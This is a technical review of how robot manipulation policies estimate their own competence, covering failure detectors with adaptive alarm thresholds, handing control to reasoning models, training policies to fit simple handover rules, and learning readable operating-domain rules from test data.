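|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

This ROC-AUC is calculated differently from the usual AUROC, so values below 0.5 don't mean that a detector is worse than guessing. The researchers varied α, the target false-alarm rate, from 0.1 to 0.9. At each setting they measured the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught, then calculated the area under the line through these points. The usual curve runs from no alarms to an alarm in every run, but this line covers only the false-alarm rates reached at these settings. A rule that always predicts failure would have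 a usual AUROC of 0.5, but here it produces the same point at every setting, so its line has no width and its area is 0.

If a detector catches 90% of failures at every setting while its false-alarm rate goes from 10% to 60%, the area under the curve over that range is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, although the usual AUROC would be at least 0.81.

The area can therefore grow because the thresholds cover a wider range, even if the detector ranks runs no better. For π0 in simulation, adding the altered runs only to the threshold calibration raised the area from 0.33 to 0.44, almost the whole gain, although the network that produces the scores hadn't changed. F1 is easier to interpret and improved in all four settings, but for π0 on the real arm it was still well below the F1 of always predicting failure.

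Some of the improvement may also come from having more failures to learn from. For π0 in simulation, the altered runs nearly doubled the failures in the training data, from 16 to 31. Adding more kinds of change, such as new lighting, table colours and passive-voice instructions, generally gave a lower F1 than extra objects and simple rewording. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because real changes may not resemble the ones they prepared for.

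### A detector that keeps learning

Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), the method of Jadhav and colleagues, learns after deployment from whether each run succeeded. A small network, trained in advance and then frozen, reduces the policy's features to a short list of numbers. A last layer computes a failure score as a weighted sum of these numbers. After every run, SFF refits the weights so that the scores are as close as possible to 1 throughout failed runs and 0 throughout successful ones. Runs count equally regardless of length, but older runs count slightly less. A penalty keeps the weights near their original values while there are few outcomes.

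The alarm threshold changes only after successful runs, because an alarm in a failed run isn't false. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a successful run without an alarm. These changes cancel out when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm.

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold can't drift far. Once it passes 1, nothing sets off an alarm and it falls again. Once it drops below 0, every run does and it rises. This limits the sum of all its moves, so after N successes

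|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.05, the limit is 21/N, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100. The bound holds however conditions change, even while the score itself is changing, but it doesn't limit missed failures.

The moving threshold comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, by Gibbs and Candès (2021). A threshold with a fixed step size keeps moving even when conditions are stable, so the false-alarm rate at any given moment fluctuates around its target. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that extra fluctuation is unavoidable for any method that forces its long-run error to shrink faster than 1/√N, as SFF does. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, show that shrinking the steps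 over time lets the threshold settle when conditions are stable. But small steps would make the threshold slower to react to a moved camera.

Jadhav and colleagues designed SFF on one set of simulated tasks, fixed its settings, and then tested it once on each of five others. Each test started with 200 ordinary runs, followed by blocks of 60 runs, each under one condition. The detector received no notice of the changes. The table shows the AUROC in runs 21 to 60 after each change, comparing only runs of the same task.

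| Test suite | Frozen detector | SFF | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.663 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new random seeds | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, retrained policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.629 |

SFF beat the frozen detector modestly on four suites and made no clear difference with the retrained policy. On LIBERO-Goal, the novelty score was the best of the main methods. A version of SFF without the pull towards the original weights did slightly better than SFF on four suites. Three of the five suites use much the same tasks, so they are not fully independent.

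The false alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9% overall, close to the 10% target, but rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. Most runs failed under some of these combinations, so there were few successes to use in adjusting the threshold.

The researchers then replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLA policies on real SO-101 arms. Each sequence began with 15 runs for training and calibration, continued with the same task, and then switched without notice to another task or policy version. After the switch, the frozen detector's AUROC averaged 0.536, close to guessing, while SFF reached 0.656. A detector restarted from scratch exactly at the switch reached 0.613. SFF improved on the frozen detector for all four policies, but it still misranks about one pair of runs in three.

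SFF took time to improve after a switch. In the first ten runs, SFF and the frozen detector both scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen detector 0.51. Before the switch, SFF scored lower than the frozen detector, 0.56 against 0.62. Most switches replaced both the task and the policy's weights, so the results don't show how well SFF would handle a policy update alone. Five calibration runs per sequence were also too few to test the 10% false-alarm target on the real data.

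### A boundary that moves after review

Suppose a safety team tests a robot with SFF, sees 59 clean trials without an alarm, and approves unsupervised work wherever SFF raises none. SFF changes its weights after the next run, so a condition that used to set off an alarm may no longer do so. One run probably moves the alarm boundary very little, but 30 runs of a new task may move it far from where it was when the team approved it. Freezing the detector would preserve the approved boundary, but on the real arms a frozen detector was almost useless after a switch.

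SFF's entire state takes up about 1 MB, so engineers could save a copy after every run and later check which boundary the robot was using when it failed. They would still have to decide how much change requires a new review.

Another option is to let the detector restrict the approved region but never extend it. The robot would work unsupervised only if the fixed region includes the current conditions and the latest version of SFF raises no alarm. If the policy and hardware stay the same, every condition that remains still has a success probability of at least 1 − ε, but the average success rate could fall. If false alarms exclude all the boxes in the warehouse example, only bags remain, and the rate drops to 91%. If a worn gripper lowers p(x) throughout the region, the fixed boundary is wrong too, and SFF may need 20 or more outcomes before it helps.

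## How is a competence estimate used to hand over control?

A robot that estimates its chance of success during a run can pass control to a more capable helper when that chance drops. In Basich and colleagues' work, the helper was a person. Recent systems use a large reasoning model, which can diagnose the problem but is slow and costs money each time. The helper must also hand control back to the policy, which may fail again if the helper leaves the arm in a position the policy can't work from.

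### Why starting conditions are not enough

Once a robot has knocked over a cup, its chance of success from the original scene no longer matters. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took simulated runs that had gone off course, found the moment when the error became lasting, and had six policies try to finish the task from there. The software recreates that moment by resetting the scene and repeating the recorded actions. Of the 200 test states on LIBERO, 42 came from ordinary failed runs, 127 from runs in which the researchers disturbed the arm's movements, and 31 from runs in which a person deliberately steered the robot into an error.

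| Policy | Success from standard starts | Success from disturbed mid-task states |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |

The size of the drop depends on how the researchers chose the disturbed states. They used four of the six policies in the table as references and kept only states from which those four had a combined success rate of 10% to 90%. The change in ranking is more informative. UnifoLM did best from standard starts, but π0.5 beat it by 16 points from disturbed states (95% confidence interval 9 to 24 points).

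The two columns are compatible because a success rate measured from the start of a task averages over the mid-task states a policy tends to reach. UnifoLM may rarely reach difficult states but often fail when it does. A robot needs p(x) for its current state to decide whether to ask for help.

In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found even larger drops in success when runs began from 2,178 states taken from policies' own failures. For example, on one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.6% of ordinary runs but only 15.6% of runs that began from a failure.

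Another controller can still recover from many of these states. On the two-armed benchmark RoboTwin, the policies in *RoboRecover* recovered from their own failures only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best alternative policy did so 58% to 70% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original policy, since the researchers chose these states because it had failed there, but it does show that handing over control can help.

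### A detector that calls for help

*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* adds a small detector, CALL, to the VLA policy π0.5. The helper is GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. CALL learns to predict the need for help, 1 − K/M, where K/M is the success share described earlier. If π0.5 finishes the task in two of ten attempts from a saved state, the target for that state is 0.8.

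The detector's input is 3,116 numbers. Of these, 2,048 summarise the images and instruction, 1,024 summarise the planned actions, and 44 describe the robot's position and basic statistics of the plan. π0.5's weights stay fixed, so only the detector's roughly 480,000 parameters need training.

The robot carries out five actions from each plan before π0.5 plans again, and CALL produces a new score each time. Control passes to Astra if at least four of the last five scores exceed a threshold, or if a single score exceeds a separate hard threshold. The four-of-five rule keeps one noisy score from triggering a handover. Slower problems may need a longer window. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) found that 10 seconds was too short to detect a robot repeating the same failed grasp, and switched to 30.

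Astra receives the camera images, the instruction, the robot's state, π0.5's plan and a record of the run so far. It either returns control to π0.5 immediately or sends 30 to 50 small corrections before deciding again. When π0.5 regains control, it makes a new plan.

The researchers ran π0.5 alone and the combined system 200 times each, five times on each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. They also saved the states where CALL first triggered a request for help and those just before Astra's first movement, then ran π0.5 alone five times from each saved state.

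| Test | Successes |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 191 of 200 (95.5%) |
| π0.5 with CALL and Astra | 195 of 200 (97.5%) |
| Combined system, runs without a call | 139 of 139 (100%) |
| π0.5 continuing alone from first-call states | 229 of 295 (77.6%) |
| π0.5 continuing alone from just before Astra's first movement | 33 of 65 (50.8%) |

CALL picks out the riskier runs. All 139 runs in which it did not request help succeeded. If those runs had failed at π0.5's usual rate of 4.5%, the chance of no failures would be only about 0.2%. But CALL may pick out these runs largely by detecting hard tasks, since on 29 of the 40 tasks it requested help in either all five runs or none.

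The evidence that the combined system succeeds more often is much weaker. The difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 1,300 runs of each system to have an 80% probability of detecting a real difference of this size. All four extra successes came from the ten long tasks, where successes rose from 43 to 47 out of 50.

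Astra moved the robot in only 13 of the 200 runs. The other 187 all succeeded, and the published counts imply that 8 of the 13 did too. π0.5 alone had a measured success rate of 50.8% from those states, so about 6.6 of the 13 would have succeeded without Astra's movements. By this estimate, Astra's movements added only one or two successes.

Even the measured rates for π0.5 alone are uncertain. On one long task, it succeeded in 3 of 25 continuations from first-call states, yet all five original runs succeeded without any movement by Astra. Making a fresh plan after the call may have helped the original runs, or the software may not have restored the saved states exactly. Li and colleagues guard against restoration errors by rejecting replays in which the robot's hand or an object ends up 2 mm or more from its original position.

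Many calls were also unnecessary. On the Object suite, ten tasks that π0.5 completed in every run on its own, CALL triggered a call for help in 19 of 50 runs. π0.5 succeeded in 95.8% of continuations from the states where it did so, and Astra moved the robot in only one of the 19 runs. The researchers suggest that the scenes were easy and similar, and that CALL's training data for them contained too many failures.

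Across all 40 tasks, Astra returned control immediately in 48 of the 61 runs with a call. Runs without a call ran at 7.83 actions per second, nearly as fast as π0.5 alone at 8.25, but the average over all runs was 2.58.

### When is help worth having?

Help can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, write the change in the success rate as

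cF − bS,

where F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without help, c is the share of failures that help rescues, and b is the share of successes that it spoils. In their tests, π0.5 succeeded about 124 times for every failure on the Object suite. Spoiling 1% of those successes would cost more than rescuing every failure would gain.

Their own system doesn't use a second model. When a small detector predicts failure, the arm retraces its recent path and the policy tries again. In 10,000 runs per policy, this raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO by 0.79 percentage points, from 96.98%. The gain was 1.60 points on the long tasks, but only 0.70 in the runs that weren't used to choose the settings. SmolVLA, a weaker policy, gained 7.4 points on the long tasks, from 61%. Retracing the arm's path doesn't put a displaced object back, so this method can't fix every failure.

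Even when help spoils nothing, a false alarm takes time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculate how many false alarms a robot can afford if it responds to each alarm by stopping and starting again. In simplified form, the break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p d s / ((1 − p) h),

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures caught, s is the cost saved by stopping a failing run early, and h is the extra cost of restarting a good one. If 5% of runs fail, the detector catches them all, and a false alarm costs twice as much as a caught failure saves, the robot can afford false alarms in 2.6% of successful runs.

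In one set of simulated tests of systems that restart the task after an alarm, the limit on the false-alarm rate was 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. None of the real detectors tested did better than never intervening. CALL's false-alarm rate on the Object suite would be far too high for such a system, but a short consultation should disrupt the task much less than a restart.

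An alarm's value also depends on what the robot can do in response. Of 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 included a moment from which the policy alone had an estimated success chance of at least 50%. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also run a scripted movement to release the object and pull back before the policy resumed.

A well-timed handover can still lead to failure. In a test in *Body and Soul* (2026), Astra supervised another policy. The policy alone completed 11 scenes that the supervised system failed, and Astra had intervened in all of them. In three, Astra's corrective grasp missed and the software then kept the gripper closed, which prevented a second attempt. Astra also intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that failed both with and without supervision. Most of these failures came from what happened after the handover. By comparison, a person who took over near the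 start of a failure in *FailPoint-X* (2026) succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, though on a different set of failures.

Choosing well between two controllers matters more than simply having both. *Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 simulated tasks with Astra and a VLA policy. The policy alone succeeded 39% of the time, and Astra alone, given a summary of one demonstration, succeeded 43% of the time. Switching between them at random gave 30%, but letting a smaller language model choose gave 60%. Astra reached 62% when it made the choice itself, but it needed more than twice as many calls. The smaller model's instructions describe which situations suit the policy. This works only if someone can put those situations into words, which is difficult when the policy's competence region has an irregular shape.

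### Training a policy to fit a simple rule

*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses this difficulty by changing the policy. A reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, runs the whole task. It finds objects, moves the arm through free space, and calls a VLA policy when the robot has to touch something. The paper uses "handoff boundary" to mean the policy's competence region for one command, where x is the robot's observation at handover.

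A policy trained on whole tasks learns mostly from demonstrations that begin at the robot's usual starting pose, so in the middle of a task it may work from only a narrow, irregular set of poses. Fang and colleagues therefore trained π0.5 only on short subtasks such as "Pick up the stapler with the left arm". For grasps, each demonstration starts with the gripper 8 to 12 cm above a suitable grasp point, shifted slightly to one side and rotated by up to 15 degrees. The training set has 2,699 demonstrations of 147 subtasks.

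The reasoning model's instructions repeat the rule that it should point the gripper at the object and stop roughly 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point before calling the policy for a grasp. The policy then runs for at most eight seconds of simulated time before the reasoning model checks the result. If the grasp failed, the reasoning model moves the gripper back above the object and tries again.

In their main test, Fang and colleagues ran their system on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0 with random backgrounds, lighting, table heights and extra objects. It succeeded in 98.4% of runs. The strongest baseline, Harness VLA, which combined the same reasoning model with a whole-task policy, succeeded in 72.0%. They also tested the new policy and the new rule separately.

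| | Original instructions | Instructions with the handover rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-task policy | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Policy trained on short segments | 93.0% | 98.4% |

The rule helped with both policies. The effect of training on short segments is harder to isolate, because the whole-task policy was a different model, LingBot-VLA. In scenes without the random changes, the two complete systems were almost equal, at 95.6% for the new one and 96.0% for Harness VLA.

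### Measuring the boundary

Fang and colleagues then tested the policy without the reasoning model, running each of the 147 subtasks from five poses in each setting. Starting from poses used in training, it succeeded in 93.2% of 735 trials in ordinary scenes and 89.8% in randomised ones. From new poses in randomised scenes, including shifts of up to 4 cm, it succeeded in 83.7%.

They also measured how far the gripper was from the nearest path in the training demonstrations when the reasoning model first called the policy. The gripper was within 40 mm of the path in 91.1% of cases, and at those distances the policy succeeded in at least 82.2% of trials. It was more than 60 mm away in 6.1% of cases, and at those distances the policy succeeded in 59.1% of trials.

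At ε = 0.1, an average success rate of 83.7% would be too low for a competence region. The complete system does much better, and only 2 of the 500 runs in the main test failed because the policy couldn't complete a contact segment. This is probably partly because the system can retry. If attempts were independent, two tries at 83.7% would succeed about 97% of the time. A region that is good enough for a supervised grasp may therefore be unsuitable for unsupervised work.

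Five trials per subtask are too few to show which subtasks the policy handles reliably. The distance measure uses only the gripper's position, so a badly tilted gripper can seem close to the training data. In one failed run, the reasoning model tilted the gripper to reach a distant alarm clock. The policy only lifted the gripper, and later attempts knocked the clock over. The instructions allow the reasoning model to depart from the poses because they describe them as suggestions.

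### Describing a region or shaping it

Suppose a policy can grasp a cup from up to 15 cm away on the left but only 6 cm on the right, and fails in a small patch directly above the handle. A short rule for when to use the policy must either exclude many positions where it succeeds or include the patch where it fails. A longer rule could match the region of success more closely, but it would take more trials to establish and be easier for a person or a reasoning model to misapply.

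In Fang and colleagues' approach, engineers first choose a rule that allows a simple set of conditions, then spread demonstrations across that set and test whether the policy succeeds throughout it. Where the policy fails, they can add demonstrations instead of exceptions to the rule. The competence region only has to contain every condition the rule allows, so it does no harm if the policy also works elsewhere.

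This approach requires permission and data to retrain the policy, and a simple rule can still omit something important. For example, a gripper 10 cm above a cup satisfies the height rule whether the cup is dry or slippery. The evidence also comes almost entirely from simulation. Fang and colleagues have so far shown only one task on a real two-armed robot, putting a pear and an orange in a bowl, and have not measured a success rate for it.

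Enlarging the region can make it harder to describe. Fang and colleagues later retrained the policy on the system's own successful runs, after which it could often do a whole task from the usual starting pose. This cut the cost per run by 41.3% and the time by 37.5% without lowering the success rate. But the 8 to 12 cm rule no longer covered every situation in which the reasoning model should call the policy, so they had to rewrite the instructions. The reasoning model now tries the whole task first and returns to short segments if progress stalls. Fang and colleagues suggest that a future policy could also output its confidence in the current state, so that the reasoning model could check each pose before handing over.

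## Can a learned region be written as rules that people can read?

Software can turn trial results into short rules such as "at least 300 lux of light", and engineers have confirmed some learned rules against handbooks and expert knowledge. An accurate rule stays short only if the region's boundary roughly follows the factors that engineers chose to measure. Otherwise, it soon becomes too long to read.

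### From 400 rollouts to one sentence

Suppose a robot picks up cups in a storeroom. Engineers run its policy 400 times, each time with a random light level from 0 to 1,000 lux and a random offset from 0 to 12 cm. The offset is the cup's distance from where cups stood in training. Unknown to the engineers, the policy always fails below 100 lux. At 100 lux or more, it always succeeds if the offset is at most 2 cm plus 1 cm for every 100 lux, succeeds half the time up to 1 cm beyond that limit, and always fails at larger offsets.

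A decision tree sorts the runs with a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one factor. To choose a question, the software tries many thresholds for every factor and keeps the one that best separates successes from failures. A common measure is the Gini impurity, the chance that two runs drawn at random from a group have different outcomes. If a share q of the group succeeds, the impurity is 2q(1 − q). About 240 of the 400 runs succeed, so it starts at 0.48. After two questions, one group contains 140 runs with a single failure, and its impurity is 0.014. The answers that lead to this group form the rule:

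light of at least 300 lux and offset of at most 6 cm.

Because the software fitted this rule to the 400 rollouts, the engineers freeze it and test it on 300 new trials, chosen at random from the region it describes. Two fail, which gives a lower bound of 97.9% on the success rate in that region, at 95% confidence.

The rule wrongly allows a small triangle of conditions, because the policy can handle offsets of only 5 cm at 300 lux and needs 400 lux to handle 6 cm. The triangle makes up 1.2% of the conditions the rule allows, so it caused few failures in the fresh trials. But in a storeroom lit at 300 to 400 lux, with cups 5 to 6 cm out of place, the robot would fail a quarter of the time.

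The rule also excludes 39% of the competence region, including every offset above 6 cm, although the policy can handle 12 cm in the brightest light. The fresh trials can't show this because they all satisfied the rule, but about 100 of the successes in the original rollouts fell outside it.

The engineers could choose other rules for the same policy:

| Rule | Share of the competence region covered | Share of allowed conditions outside the region |
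|---|---|---|
| At least 300 lux and at most 6 cm | 61% | 1.2% |
| At least 400 lux and at most 6 cm | 53% | None |
| At least 200 lux and at most 4 cm, or at least 600 lux and at most 8 cm | 71% | None |
| Five steps, from "at least 100 lux and at most 3 cm" to "at least 900 lux and at most 11 cm" | 87% | None |
| At least 100 lux, and at most 2 cm plus 1 cm per 100 lux | 100% | None |

A rule with one limit for light and one for offset can cover at most 53% without admitting any failures. A second step adds 18 percentage points, and the best third step would add only nine more. The last rule is exact and still short, but an ordinary decision tree can't find it unless someone first suggests the combination of light and offset, because each split tests a single factor.

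### Learning a monitor from simulated runs

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to learn a monitor, a program that reads the current conditions and warns when a system is about to leave its safe domain. The example is TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller uses this estimate to steer the aircraft.

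An engineer describes the possible surroundings in a programming language called Scenic. For TaxiNet, the description covers times from 6 am to 6 pm, rain in a third of cases, and starting positions up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. Software samples scenes from this description, simulates each one and checks the run against a safety specification. For example, the aircraft must not stay more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than ten time steps. The sampling program can also use earlier results to concentrate on scenes that are likely to cause failures.

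The next step is to discard everything that the aircraft couldn't measure reliably in operation. Torfah and colleagues suggest basing the monitor on the weather and the time of day rather than on the camera images and TaxiNet's own output, which may be at fault. *SAFE* does the opposite and uses a policy's internal features. Torfah and colleagues' monitor lacks information about the current image, but people can understand its inputs and check them independently.

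The software then cuts each run into short windows and labels each one by whether the aircraft breaks the specification a few steps later. That delay, the prediction horizon, should be long enough for a person or a simpler controller to take over. Window length also matters because TaxiNet may recover from a small patch of skid marks but leave the runway after a long one, and a monitor that reads only the latest moment can't distinguish the two.

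Finally, the software has to resolve contradictions, because two windows can look identical after the discarding step but have different outcomes. These contradictions are useful for learning a competence region. If 30 of 100 identical windows lead to failure, the success probability given what the monitor can read is about 70%, and assigning one label to all 100 would hide this.

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, tests a later version of this approach. It formally defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of observation sequences after which no possible continuation breaks the specification within the prediction horizon. This amounts to a competence region with ε = 0. Cluitmans points out that an observation that leads to a violation only 0.1% of the time would fall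 outside this domain, even though continuing might be acceptable in practice.

In the experiments, a simulated car had to avoid a parked one. The monitor used data from the last five time steps: the distance from each of the moving car's front corners to the parked car, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. It had to predict a collision one second ahead, and the car braked when the monitor raised an alarm.

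Cluitmans trained a first decision tree on simulated runs, then put it in the car and ran 2,000 new simulations. Cluitmans added the windows in which the tree missed a crash or gave a false alarm to the training data as counterexamples, trained a new tree and repeated the cycle 50 times.

| Scenario | Crashes without a monitor | Crashes with the final monitor | Runs with an alarm | Nodes in the final tree |
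|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car crashes only if both cars are in the same lane, and the monitor reads whether they are | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% | 3 |
| Cars start in random lanes | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 213 |
| Car pulls out of a parking space behind the parked car | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% | 415 |

The first tree is a perfect one-line rule because Cluitmans gave it the one fact that decided the outcome. In the parking scenario, the alarm went off in 74% of runs although only 35% would have ended in a crash, so at least 60% of the safe runs must have triggered it. Cluitmans attributes these false alarms to overfitting, meaning the tree learned accidental details of its training data.

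The final tree for the parking scenario has 208 end points, and the path to each one is a separate rule. A person could trace the path behind a single alarm, but would struggle to work out from all 208 rules where the car is safe.

Part of the problem is that a crash depends on distance and speed together. A car closing in at 10 metres per second needs twice as much distance as one closing in at 5 to have the same time before impact. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this sloping boundary with steps, as in the storeroom example. Cluitmans suggests questions that combine several features, or other classifiers such as neural networks. It might be simpler to give the tree the distance divided by the closing speed, and the rule would remain readable.

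### Rules for when a system fails

Software testers use similar methods to find the conditions under which a program should not be expected to work. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) learn "failure models", which are sets of rules in the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN the test fails". They tested a program that manages network traffic, an aircraft autopilot and several smaller control programs. Every test produced a score, and a negative score meant the test had failed.

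One way to choose tests is to pick them near the boundary. The software fits a tree to the scores, finds the groups whose average scores lie just above and just below zero, and samples close to the thresholds that define those groups. If one threshold is 10, the next test uses a value between 9.5 and 10.5.

Another way is to predict the scores with a surrogate model, as Moss and colleagues did for failures. If the surrogate is typically off by 2, a predicted score of 8 counts as a pass without a real test. With a predicted score of −1, the true score could be on either side of zero, so the software runs the program to find out. Jodat and colleagues trained seven types of surrogate together and always used whichever was most accurate at the time.

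The table shows how well the resulting rules predicted failures on random tests, averaged over 16 requirements.

| Way of choosing tests | Share of failures the rules caught | Share of predicted failures that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83% | 57% |
| Near the boundary, using a regression tree | 85% | 64% |
| Near the boundary, using logistic regression | 87% | 62% |
| Surrogates | 88% | 72% |

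Sampling near the boundary gave better rules than random tests, and surrogates gave better rules still because they could label many more points in the same time. If an engineer used the best rules as an operating domain, the domain would include 12% of the failing conditions, and 28% of the conditions it excluded would work.

Jodat and colleagues used software that generates rules directly instead of growing a tree. When they built trees with the settings of an earlier system, they got 40% more rules and 10% more predicates, which are single comparisons such as "throttle at most 0.1". One reason is that a tree has to test the same condition first for every run. Suppose a robot drops any cup that is both heavy and wet, and separately fails in the dark. If the tree tests light first, it may have to test weight and wetness in both branches. A list of rules could cover heavy, wet cups with the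 single rule "IF heavy and wet, THEN fail".

Many of the learned rules described spurious failures, which occur because a test breaks an assumption about the system's surroundings, not because the system is faulty. For instance, the autopilot had to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds. One rule predicted failure if the pilot pointed the nose down and left the throttle almost closed for the first 300 seconds, when no autopilot could climb under those conditions. Such assumptions are often not written down, but the software recovered this one from test results.

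The researchers checked only rules whose conditions had led to failure in every test. According to the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules described spurious failures. The remaining nine could reflect either real faults or further missing assumptions. A network engineer with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven network rules. One of them predicts poor call quality when the combined traffic in three priority classes exceeds 75% of their combined maximum. The engineer said experience alone would not have led to this rule, and the program's source code does give those classes priority over the others.

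The software could find that rule only because the researchers had given it sums of traffic classes as inputs. They tried 248 sets of inputs and kept the two that produced accurate rules. A robot engineer could likewise give the software combinations of light and offset, then check the chosen rule with new trials.

These checks confirm only that the excluded conditions are bad, so the policy may still fail in the remaining ones. If a policy fails half the time in dim light, a list of conditions that always cause failure won't include dim light. It also won't include untested conditions, so they would be allowed by default. An operating domain should instead list the conditions in which the policy succeeds at least 1 − ε of the time, and exclude everything else.

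Readers can also easily mistake a failure rule for a guarantee that the robot will succeed whenever one of the rule's conditions isn't met. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that hits an obstacle on a crowded track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash without any of the others. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent that crash, though the car might still hit something else. Similarly, if a robot has a failure rule for shiny cups in dim light, brighter light won't necessarily help, because another failure rule may apply to shiny cups in bright light.

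Rules are also only as readable as their terms. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) search for runs in which a trained policy fails and then extract rules that describe them. To make the search manageable, they group states together if the policy's predicted rewards for each possible action round up to the same numbers. This can help predict failures, but two states in the same group may have little in common physically, so a warehouse manager couldn't use a rule such as "IF the robot enters group 17, THEN it fails", even though it is short.

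### A domain built around recorded conditions

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid rules altogether. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, build an ODD from recorded conditions that are already known to belong to it. Each recorded condition x_i becomes an anchor point with an affinity of

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i)).

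The affinity is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σ_i sets how far the anchor's influence reaches along each factor. Software calculates it from the distances between neighbouring anchors, and gives isolated anchors a shorter reach. The anchors' affinities combine into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and x belongs to the domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. Suppose two anchors near x have affinities of 0.6 and 0.5. The combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.7 the condition is inside the domain, although neither anchor alone would have been enough.

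Engineers can also supply samples that must stay outside the region, where the combined affinity has to be below a small limit, such as 0.1. The software finds the excluded sample with the highest combined affinity and shrinks Σ_i for the anchor that contributes most to it. It repeats this until every excluded sample is below the limit. If x in the example were an excluded sample and each step halved Σ_i, each step would square the chosen anchor's affinity. The first step would turn 0.6 into 0.36 and lower the combined affinity from 0.8 to 0.68. After five steps, the combined affinity would be about 0.08.

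The main test used data for an aircraft collision avoidance system, with 622,110 anchors for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. The researchers set the threshold to exclude about 10% of new in-domain samples that resemble the recordings. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were in the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the in-domain test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because much of the domain was missing from the recordings.

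The method follows irregular boundaries much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. When Christensen and colleagues cut a region out of the vertical domain, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the gap. The anchors wrongly accepted 4%, which fell to 0.6% after the software shrank them around excluded samples.

The labels record whether a condition belongs to the domain, not whether the system succeeded in it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the recordings remain inside the domain. A robot that often operated in dim light would have many anchors there, even if it often failed.

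Using successful rollouts as anchors and failed rollouts as excluded samples doesn't work when the same condition can lead to either success or failure. In a region where the policy succeeds 95% of the time, 1,000 rollouts would create about 50 holes, and further testing would create more. Ignoring the failures wouldn't work either, because 20 successes would produce the same affinity whether there were 20 failures nearby or none.

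One possible change is to use the affinities as weights in an average of outcomes,

p̂(x) = [α_1(x)y_1 + … + α_N(x)y_N] / [α_1(x) + … + α_N(x)],

where every rollout is now an anchor and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the weights around x add up to 40 and failures account for 2 of that, the estimated success rate is 95%. If they add up to 0.5 and no failure is nearby, the estimate is 100% but has almost no evidence behind it. An engineer would therefore require both a high estimate and enough weight nearby. The second requirement does the job of the original affinity, which is to check whether a condition resembles those in the data.

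The result would be a learned competence region that people still couldn't read as a whole. They could see why the software accepted a particular condition by looking at the nearest rollouts, and they could repeat the calculation and get the same answer because the method contains no randomness. But nobody could look through 622,110 anchors and notice that a dangerous combination of conditions was missing.

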